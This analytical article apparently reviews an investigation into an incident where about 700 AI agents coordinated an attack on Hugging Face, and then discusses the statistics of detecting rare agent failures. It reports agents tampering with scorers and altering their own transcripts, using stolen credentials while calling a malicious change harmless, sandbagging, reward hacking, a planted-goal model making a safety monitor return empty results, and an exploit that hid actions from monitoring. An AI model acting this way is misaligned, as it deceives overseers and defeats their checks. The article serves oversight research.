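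OpenAI had found the first 285 with a keyword search for signs of known steps in the intrusion. This kind of search misses agents that did something the searchers didn't know about. After the first visit, the investigators proposed a broader collection but offered to continue with the existing one if they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose to continue, saying that collecting everything would take substantially longer.

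On the second visit, the investigators estimated how much of the activity the 285 transcripts covered. They drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack. An analysis agent searched the transcripts for the authors and found three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six of the same 15, so the agent had missed half of the authors who were there. Both results are imprecise, since three of 15 is compatible with a true share of 7% to 45%, and six of 15 with 20% to 64%. OpenAI then checked about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them to the transcripts. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

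OpenAI then collected 1,196 transcripts by searching for any agent that had interacted with the main board. Some of them were already in the first set. When the investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages, the analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. It linked another six to an agent in the set without finding the action. (The published table adds up to 101, so one message may appear twice.)

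This kind of check is valuable because it uses a second record of the same events. The investigators could not have learned from the 285 transcripts alone that most of the others were missing.

On the third visit, the investigators also learned from the larger set that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one organising much of the cheating. They had first taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

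### Sorting the messages

The investigators sorted the messages on the board in two ways. First, they and their analysis agents wrote keyword patterns that classified each message mainly by how it began. For example, a message that opened with "ask" counted as a question. The table leaves out 5,161 files.

| Type of message | Number, July 7–13 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing or ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
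| Questions or requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The name of the largest category is misleading because its patterns also match greetings, thanks, apologies and acknowledgements. The table therefore isn't evidence that half the messages contained useful information. Another 75,169 entries matched no pattern and stayed unclassified. The investigators believe most were file fragments, and they chose not to add looser patterns that might have produced more false matches.

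The start of a message doesn't show which project it belonged to, so the second method used context. For each section of a transcript, Sol picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, and explained them. This produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the board contained, partly because some were messages that agents had tried and failed to post. An analysis agent drew up 56 categories of work, and GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, assigned each message to one.

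The investigators grouped the 56 categories into broader ones. They merged two of these, tampering with transcripts and tampering with or tricking the scorer, because Terra was very unreliable at telling them apart. Merging was better than publishing two unreliable figures, but the resulting chart can't show how much of the agents' effort went into altering records that investigators would later rely on. Reading 300 random messages from the merged category, with their context, would be enough to estimate the split to within about six percentage points.

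Wijk and colleagues don't report precision or recall for these classifiers, or for the twelve searches. They did the sorting by project at the last minute and had no chance to inspect what context Terra received. By the standards Dubois and colleagues set for validating a scanner, the charts are rough descriptions of the board rather than measurements.

### What people checked

The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with parts of many transcripts. Analysis agents chose most of those parts, but some were random and OpenAI staff pointed out others.

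The investigators' best-tested result is their timing of the agents' actions. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had seen the time. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and compared them with the estimates. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of these. However, the tests mostly covered stretches with many known times, and the worst error was about nine hours. The report's order of events is still much better supported than its account of motives.

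An analysis agent tagged the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to inspect these tags carefully, and they believe the two motives were often hard to separate. The tags alone only weakly support one of the report's main conclusions, that agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer and not to steal answers. Stronger evidence is that the agents could already produce correct flags, but wrongly thought the scorer would reject flags they had obtained improperly.

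Checking by hand exposed some serious mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. Transluce warns about this error when a model makes direct comparisons. The investigators also asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up, but it did find real examples of conflict between agents.

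### Nine runs out of thirty

One coordinating agent, PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction), gave assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. To find out how far its influence extended, Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 runs. Nine had at some point received an assignment from it, directly or through other agents.

The report gives no interval for this share. One standard choice for small samples is the Wilson interval,

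$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.3$ and $n = 30$, it runs from about 17% to 48%. If the sample represents the 1,200 agents on the board, somewhere between 200 and 575 of them received such an assignment. The evidence supports the claim that this agent reached a large part of the group, but not a claim that it reached a third or a half.

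The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of the 30 runs. Its calculation treats every tracing result as correct, which is a strong assumption when analysis agents did most of the tracing. If the tracing missed a quarter of the true cases and added no false ones, the best estimate would rise from 30% to 40%. If it missed none but wrongly linked 10% of the runs that were not true cases, the estimate would fall to 22%.

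Even a perfect count of the agents that received assignments wouldn't measure the coordinator's control over them, because an agent that ignored its only assignment counts the same as one that followed orders for days. Many agents were also already working on these projects before the coordinator got involved. The investigators separately estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, falling from about 20% at first to about 5% by July 11. They could have narrowed the estimate of its reach to within about five percentage points by tracing 320 runs, and then read a few dozen of those by hand to measure the tracing errors.

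### Activity missing from the data

In the final tracing test, 99 of 100 messages from the main board were traced to an agent in the dataset. This suggests that these agents wrote well over 95% of the board's messages, though the 95% interval starts just below 95%. The transcripts are less complete than the list of agents, because some end early and others lost short periods when the software restarted. The investigators estimate that they have a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

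The missing tenth may not be random, since some of the agents' experiments could crash their runs. If it were random, it would make little difference to findings about hundreds of agents. The test also doesn't cover agents that communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication in the shared repository, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. Agents also exchanged files on outside services. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified on the board and opened or ran far fewer, so much of the recorded material remains unread.

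The largest omission is activity outside the period the investigators studied. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May, and that they continued compromising its systems after July 13. The investigators covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their data came from the last week of that period, so their statements that something did not happen apply to that week.

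### An analyst model that took part in the incident

Sol was the main analyst and also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators couldn't question the other model because OpenAI had shut it down and closed it off even to its own researchers. Wijk and colleagues accept that Sol may have "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture" when it analysed the logs. They noticed no specific lie, but they aren't confident they would have detected one. They add that reading about agents secretly cooperating might have made Sol more inclined to do the same.

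There is direct evidence of a milder problem. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as a harmless test. Sol's write-up did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" in an interview quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

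This bias matters most for findings that something rarely happened, because they come with no passage for a person to check. The findings most at risk are that agents seldom tried to deceive people and that almost none considered alerting them. Sol returned ten cases of agents considering an alert, but only three to six were real, and none of those agents acted on the idea. The investigators could correct the false cases by reading them, but a charitable reader would also be likely to overlook deception, which would make the agents look better.

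A second analysis agent based on the same model gives little protection, as the case of the malicious change shows. A better check would be to give a sample of the transcripts to a model from another company and have people read the cases where the two disagree. The report doesn't state whether OpenAI would have allowed this. The two models can still miss the same things, so people would also need to read some transcripts in which neither found anything.

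### Records that were not all accurate

The agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. An early search for deception missed this. The investigators noticed it only on the third visit, while following up that search, and then ran a new search for altered records. The new search found at least 96 affected transcripts but missed some cases the investigators already knew about, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

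All the alterations the investigators saw were obvious tests, and none seemed to serve a larger purpose. But obvious alterations are also the easiest to find. The investigators saw no cases of intermediate severity, which they argue they would expect to see if agents had made far more ambitious changes. This argument is sensible, but it relies partly on the same model to recognise the intermediate cases.

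Small changes to 7% of the transcripts could hardly affect a finding such as the count of 700 agents in the attack. They matter more for claims about what one agent did at one moment, which an analyst would normally settle by looking at the log. Investigators need to check those claims against records that the agents couldn't reach. One such record is Hugging Face's own account of when it cut off access, which matches the transcripts. The message board is a weaker check because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained enough access that they could have edited it. The investigators think that significant changes to the board are unlikely but can't exclude them.

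### Who set the terms

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the investigation to the week of the attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. METR had called for much wider access in such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requests, and the table compares them with what the investigators got.

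| METR's request | Access in this investigation |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| See complete transcripts | Nearly complete for the main board, July 7–13 |
| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | None, since the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report before publication. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment apart from the API credits. They praise OpenAI for inviting them back twice and sharing more data when they asked. OpenAI says it also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its own key findings.

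METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They admit that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

That reply is credible for what the report says, since many of its findings are embarrassing for OpenAI. But it doesn't address the complaint about scope, because even honest investigators couldn't describe events they weren't allowed to study. Outsiders also can't easily check how the investigators interpreted the logs. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty.

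## Failures too rare to form a cluster

About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, so even an incomplete set of transcripts contained plenty of examples. Other serious failures may happen only a handful of times in a very large collection. Suppose a company has 100,000 runs, and in ten of them the agent deleted a customer's backups and reported that they were safe. Nobody at the company knows about it. The failure's prevalence is 0.01%, about 180 times lower than that of the severe overselling Zhang measured in public coding sessions.

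### What a random sample can rule out

If a share $p$ of runs contains the failure, a randomly chosen run is free of it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independently chosen runs are all free of it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding at least one case is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.0001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the chance of finding at least one case is 9.5%, so someone who reads 1,000 of the company's runs will probably find none. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 26,000. The formula gives nearly 30,000 because it allows for picking the same run twice.

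The formula also shows how little an empty sample proves. Setting $(1-p)^n$ to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3% after 1,000 runs without a failure. That would mean 300 cases in the company's collection instead of ten.

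Studies of AI monitors often use far fewer than 1,000 runs. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a panel of reviewers raised no false alarms on 38 honest runs. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.9% on the false-positive rate, and the paper's slightly different method gives 9.1%. A rate of 9% would produce 9,000 false flags in 100,000 honest runs.

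The rule assumes that runs are independent, but agent runs often aren't. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter agent model, describes an audit of 4,352 runs that confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated attempts at the same task. If a failure depends on a flaw in one task, 1,000 runs spread over 50 tasks offer only about 50 chances to find it. If none of those runs shows the failure, the rule gives an upper limit of 6% of tasks. Finding no failures in one run from each of 1,000 tasks would lower that limit to 0.3%.

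### Ten cases in a clustering pipeline

Clustering tools process all 100,000 runs, so none of the ten cases is lost to sampling. But each case has to get through several stages before a person sees it. The survival rates below are assumptions, chosen only to show how the losses compound.

| Stage | What has to happen | Assumed survival rate | Cases left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | The summary mentions the deleted backups | 60% | 6.0 |
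| Clustering | The case lands in a group of similar cases | 30% | 1.8 |
| Labelling | The label describes the failure | 50% | 0.9 |
| Human review | A person opens the cluster and recognises the problem | 70% | 0.63 |

Each case has a 6.3% chance of reaching a person who recognises it. If the ten cases passed or failed each stage independently, the chance that at least one was recognised would be $1-(1-0.063)^{10}$, or 48%.

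Ten similar summaries probably wouldn't be found or missed independently, because they will tend to end up in the same cluster, with the same label and the same reviewer. If each of the last three stages either keeps or loses all ten, the chance of finding anything is about $0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.7$, or 10.5%. That is hardly better than reading 1,000 runs at random, although reading a few hundred labels takes much less work.

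If the ten cases are either all clustered or all missed, a better summariser barely helps, because each summary already has a 60% chance of mentioning the failure and at least one of the ten almost certainly will. Raising the clustering rate from 30% to 60% would double the chance of success. If the tool's minimum cluster size is above ten, as Clio's may be, the clustering rate is zero and no other improvement helps.

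The summariser matters more if it makes the same omission every time. If its prompt asked only what the user requested, all ten summaries would be about tidying up storage. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* shows how much evidence can be lost before review. When a panel of three reviewers received the full transcripts of 33 cheating runs it had previously missed, it caught 21 of them. In many cases, the transcript included an explicit statement that the agent could read the answers used for scoring, while the final code hid that it had read them.

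### A thousand false flags for ten true ones

Suppose the company learns about the deleted backups and writes a rubric for an LLM judge. The judge has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and it reads every run. It flags 9.8 of the ten true cases on average. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990 runs, which is 1,000 false cases. With recall $r$ and false-positive rate $a$, precision is

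$$\frac{rp}{rp + a(1-p)},$$

or just under 1% here. Both error rates look excellent, but the failure is so rare that false flags outnumber true ones by a hundred to one.

The judge is still very useful, because a person who reads the 1,010 flagged runs will find almost all the cases, whereas 1,010 random runs would contain 0.1 cases on average. Reading the flagged runs at ten minutes each would take about 168 hours. A company might accept that once, after an incident, but not every week. Reviewers who have just dismissed 99 harmless runs may also dismiss the next one too quickly.

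For half of the flags to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. It would be hard to show that a judge's rate was that low because, by the rule of three, the judge would have to process about 30,000 runs known to be clean without a false flag.

The main public dataset for testing such judges is much smaller. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, but people have confirmed only 1,014 as benign. A judge that flagged none of those 1,014 could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which would mean 300 false flags in the company's collection. Another 8,229 transcripts are presumed benign, but METR expects about 6% of those labels, or some 490, to be wrong, which is far too many for measuring a false-positive rate of one in 10,000.

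### Auditors that catch 98% of reward hacking

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used the MALT data to test newer models as auditors, partly in response to the Hugging Face investigation. They reran METR's tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). A year earlier, METR's best monitors had caught 80% to 90% at the same false-positive rate. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs, which is a problem for anyone planning to rely on a single auditor.

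OpenTools' news summary of the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports 98% recall for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If that ratio comes from the same 5% setting, about 3% of the runs contained reward hacking. The ratio would be far worse for a rarer behaviour. In the company's collection, a judge with a 5% false-positive rate would raise 5,000 false alarms for ten real catches.

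Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not when it is important to catch nearly every case. The first part holds only for fairly common behaviours, because prevalence is hard to estimate when the flagged rate is close to the false-positive rate. The ten failures would raise the company's flagged rate only from 5% to 5.009%, and chance variation in the number of false flags would hide the difference.

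The 98% figure also depends on which cases are in the test. METR found its natural examples of reward hacking by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "hack" and "exploit", and using models to classify transcripts, and people then reviewed the results. All three methods could miss a subtle exploit with an ordinary score, so the dataset probably contains too few of the cases that are hardest to find. Every auditor in Hall and Thompson's test caught the run in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the scoring function after reasoning that "the official scorer will believe every submission is correct".

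The sandbagging result has a different weakness. METR searched for natural sandbagging and found no severe examples, so it created most of that part of the dataset by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its work and then having another model delete mentions of the instruction from Claude's reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious, and that good performance on the dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

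Other studies show that recall varies with the kind of misbehaviour. *hacktrace* (2026) found that MultiMax, a detector of cheating in code, caught 92% of shortcuts overall but only 71% where the agent could edit the tests, at a false-positive rate of 1%. *RH-Detect* (2026) found that four strong judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, two collections of long agent transcripts, than on its other four sources. If the deleted backups resemble the harder cases, the judge's average recall will overstate its chance of catching them.

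False-positive rates vary too, because some harmless runs look more suspicious than others. An agent that tries hard, fails and submits incomplete work may look like one that cheated. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. Its main target for a monitor is a false-alarm rate of at most 20% on honest failures. If half the company's agents failed honestly, a monitor at that limit would flag 10,000 of them. A judge tested mostly on successful runs could have a much higher false-positive rate in use than in testing.

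### Estimating the types nobody has seen

The company might also want to know how many failures belong to types that nobody has found yet. There is a simple estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If readers sort $N$ observations into types, and $N_1$ of those types appear exactly once, the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen type is about

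$$\frac{N_1}{N}.$$

To see why, suppose we remove one of the $N$ observations at random and treat it as the next to arrive. It will look new only if no other observation shares its type, which is true of $N_1$ of the $N$ observations.

Suppose people read 1,000 failed runs and sort them into 40 failure types, 12 of which appear only once. The estimate is that about 1.2% of further failures (12/1,000) will belong to types that aren't on the list. That figure is uncertain by roughly 0.35 percentage points either way, and it doesn't measure how many types are missing or how serious they are. The 1.2% could come from one moderately rare type or a hundred very rare ones.

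Clustering makes this estimate too low because it merges types seen only once into larger groups. If k-means divides the same 1,000 failures into 20 groups, the 12 unusual ones will probably join groups whose labels describe something else. $N_1$ and the estimate both become zero, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the list was complete. Deleting rare labels, as LOGOS does, has the same effect and can also make a codebook appear to have reached saturation.

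Very detailed labels cause the opposite error. A model that writes a new phrase for nearly every run might produce 900 types that each appear once in 1,000 observations, which would give an estimate of 90%. The estimate makes sense only if people or models merge labels that mean the same thing and keep the rest, however rare.

Repeated attempts at the same task also distort the count. The four hacks in the *Occamy-1.0* audit might count as a type seen four times, but all came from one task. Counting the tasks in which each type appears would give a better estimate of what new tasks might reveal.

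### Tests with planted behaviours

Researchers can't tell what a search of real transcripts missed, because nobody has the full list of failures. They can get a known total by planting something themselves, such as an opportunity to misbehave. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports Roth and colleagues' argument that inspecting transcripts afterwards is unreliable, and that researchers should instead build detectable loopholes into the environment. A program can then check for certain whether an agent used one.

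*BAITBENCH* (2026) does this with optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its judges classified about 57% of 1,258 runs as reward hacking. GLM-5.2, a judge from another model family, classified 59.5% as reward hacking, and its labels matched those of one original judge on 96.4% of runs and those of the other on 93.5%. This suggests that the judges' model families had little effect on the overall rate. But because the behaviour appears in more than half the runs, the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can find a behaviour that appears in one run in 10,000.

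The other way is to plant the behaviour itself. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a set of research agent transcripts containing both natural and synthetic hacks. The judge has to identify the commands that carried out the hack, so it gets no credit for flagging the right run for the wrong reason.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested agents that investigate other models. One of them, a broad red-teaming agent, talked to ten test models, each with a different implanted behaviour, and looked for anything concerning. It uncovered seven of the ten behaviours, but with so few tested, this 70% recall has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89%.

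This search was easier than finding ten bad runs in a fixed collection, because the red-teaming agent could question a model, follow up on a strange answer and try again. An analyst working from finished transcripts can't generate more examples. The result is evidence that a broad search can find behaviours nobody specified in advance, but it doesn't show that such a search would find 70% of rare failures in logs.

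Implanted behaviours also allow fair comparisons between tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that researchers can start many auditing agents from the same state and measure whether a tool raises their average success. According to *Automated auditing*, an unofficial summary of the work, a separate investigator agent succeeded 13% of the time, and combining several investigations raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Repeating an investigation can help a good deal, but someone still has to recognise which of the conflicting reports is right.

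Later tests have covered more serious behaviours. In 2026 Anthropic examined a model with a planted goal of sabotaging the company. In one transcript, someone asked the model to repair a crashing safety monitor, and it made the detection functions return empty results instead. The researchers say the main limitation is that they studied overt sabotage. An auditor might miss a model that introduces a small, plausible bug without writing about its hidden goal.

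Another 2026 test, *How good are slop-vestigators?*, used records of a real incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents had been active on a wiki. Models received the site's records with almost no explanation and had ten minutes, 30 minutes or two hours to write a report of up to 3,000 words. The researchers scored the reports by how many known findings they included. OpenAI's models were less likely than other models to identify the swarm as coming from a company's internal deployment. This was still true after the researchers changed the names in the data to Anthropic and Claude, so loyalty to OpenAI probably doesn't explain it. Using a real incident is more realistic than planting a behaviour, but a model loses no marks for missing something that the human investigators also missed.

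The most relevant test for the company would be to plant ten runs with a known failure among the 100,000 and see whether the pipeline finds them. Researchers should repeat the test many times, with ten runs of a different failure each time. Planting 100 runs of the same failure would also measure recall more precisely than a single test with ten, but it would be too easy because 100 similar runs might form a cluster when ten wouldn't. The analysts shouldn't know what the researchers have planted, and some of the failures should look like ordinary work.

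Some of the runs the company believes are clean will probably also contain real failures. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* reports that two of the 40 runs selected as examples of honest behaviour contained hacks that an automatic audit had missed. Without a careful check, the reviewers who spotted those hacks would have been marked as raising false alarms.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

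An evaluator with only 1,000 runs may want to predict what will happen in the next 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for predicting failures that haven't appeared yet. A single answer to a prompt either shows the behaviour or doesn't, but if the model answers the same prompt many times, the share of answers that show it gives a probability, which may be small without being zero. They call this the prompt's elicitation probability.

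The risk often comes mainly from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and look at $S(\psi)$, the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. For many distributions, extreme value theory predicts that the upper tail is close to a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the small sample and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. If the scores keep following the line, every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor. The following invented example uses a factor of two thirds.

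| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability | $-\log p$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.1 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.1 | Forecast |

Trying each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly produce no failures. According to the forecast, a set of 100,000 prompts will probably include one that produces the failure about once in 60 attempts.

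The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority must have been very wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a normal distribution of scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

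Jones and colleagues also tested whether models would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, across 100,000 generated system prompts. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.05 on the probability scale. However, they warn that answers to these multiple-choice questions may not reflect what models do in more open-ended situations.

The forecasts assume that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the tail. If a few prompts fail for a reason that doesn't affect the others, a sample that misses those prompts won't reveal it. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues say they didn't study cases where users or attackers change what they ask.

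The second assumption is questionable for simulated tests of agents. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how well transcripts from an automated auditing tool could pass for real use. In audits for reward hacking, the average "realism win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, which is somewhat reassuring, but other behaviours might depend more on whether the situation seems real.

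The evaluator must also already know which behaviour to measure, because the method forecasts whether a named failure will occur and can't discover one that nobody has described. It needs many attempts at each prompt, or direct access to the probability of a particular piece of text. Jones and colleagues took 100 or 500 answers per prompt when they checked for useful instructions in general. For agents, 100 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would be 100,000 runs, as many as the company's whole collection. The method is most practical when evaluators can restart a run from a saved point and repeat only a short part of it, such as the decision to delete a backup.

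### Ways to find the ten

The company has several other ways to choose which runs a person reads when it can't rely on clusters. The comparison below again uses invented figures and assumes that people recognise the failure whenever they see it.

| Method | Assumption | Runs a person reads | True cases found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | None | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Outlier search | Each case has a 10% chance of being among the oddest 1% of runs | 1,000 | 1.0 |
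| Sampling weighted by severity | Eight cases are in the 5% of runs with dangerous permissions | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| Cheap filter, then a judge | The filter passes 90% of true cases and 5% of all runs | 59 | 8.8 |
| Judge on every run | The judge has 98% recall and a 1% false-positive rate | 1,010 | 9.8 |

Outlier search ranks runs by how far their embeddings lie from those of other runs. It doesn't need a description of the failure, but a run often stands out only because its task was unusual. If the tool measures the distance to the nearest five runs, a group of ten similar failures will rank low, because each has nine close neighbours. Measuring the distance to the twentieth-nearest run would avoid this. Hodoscope doesn't solve the problem of finding rare failures, because Zhong and colleagues designed it to find differences between groups rather than rare actions.

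Sampling weighted by severity means reading more of the runs where a failure would do the most harm. In the table, people read 800 of the 5,000 runs with permission to delete data and 200 of the other 95,000. This raises the chance of finding at least one case from about 10% to 75%. If the table's assumption about where the cases are is wrong, and all ten are among the other runs, the chance falls to 2%, so people should always read some runs that look safe. Weighting makes sense because most misbehaviour is minor. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents reported by users, and a model rated 3.4% of them severe and 40.7% negligible. The reports are unverified, and people are probably more likely to report serious harm, so the severe share of all misbehaviour could be even lower.

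A cheap filter saves money and removes many false flags. In the table, the judge reads only the 5,000 runs that the filter passes, so a 1% false-positive rate produces 50 false flags instead of 1,000. That calculation assumes the filter and the judge make unrelated mistakes. The judge is probably more likely to flag a harmless run if the filter also found it suspicious, so the real number would be higher. Any real failure that the filter rejects is also lost, because the judge never reads it. *RH-Detect* found a similar problem with filtering inside transcripts, where a strong judge performed worse if a weaker model chose which excerpts it saw. Filters based on facts that a program can check, such as a high score after very little work, are less likely to make the same mistakes as the judge.

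Reading every log is practical for moderately large collections. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) had a judge give each of 1,300 long software runs a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score around 0.3 meant a first step towards an exploit, such as probing the program that checks the work, and 0.85 or more meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. Graded scores let people read the most suspicious runs first and continue for as long as they have time. The cost depends on how carefully the model reads. If the company's runs average 100,000 tokens, the total could range from $2,500 at Clio's prices to $30 million at the Hugging Face investigation's average cost per transcript.

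The last two rows of the table look much better than the others because they assume that the judge can recognise the behaviour as a failure. If it classifies the deletion of backups as routine maintenance, it will flag the ten cases no more often than any other run. Its 1,000 flags will contain 0.1 true cases on average, the same as a random sample. Broader rubrics may help, as may searching the environment for weaknesses before reading any transcripts. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* describes an audit that found 219 distinct flaws in ten agent benchmarks and produced working exploits. A judge can be instructed to check transcripts for specific flaws like these.

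A judge that reads every run separately can still miss a pattern that spans several runs. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) addresses this with Meerkat, which examines transcripts together. It found nearly four times as many examples of reward hacking on Cybench as earlier audits.

Transcripts may not contain enough evidence even when a model reads all of them. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that saw only the task, the transcript and the outcome missed 65% of reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of legitimate runs. The correct labels often depended on the grader's source code and on records of whether an attempt had affected the score. In the company's case, the agent reports that the backups are safe, so a record from the storage system may be the easiest way to find the ten runs. Reading every stored log would also miss any actions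 that were never logged. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports an exploit that could have kept hundreds of agent actions from being monitored.
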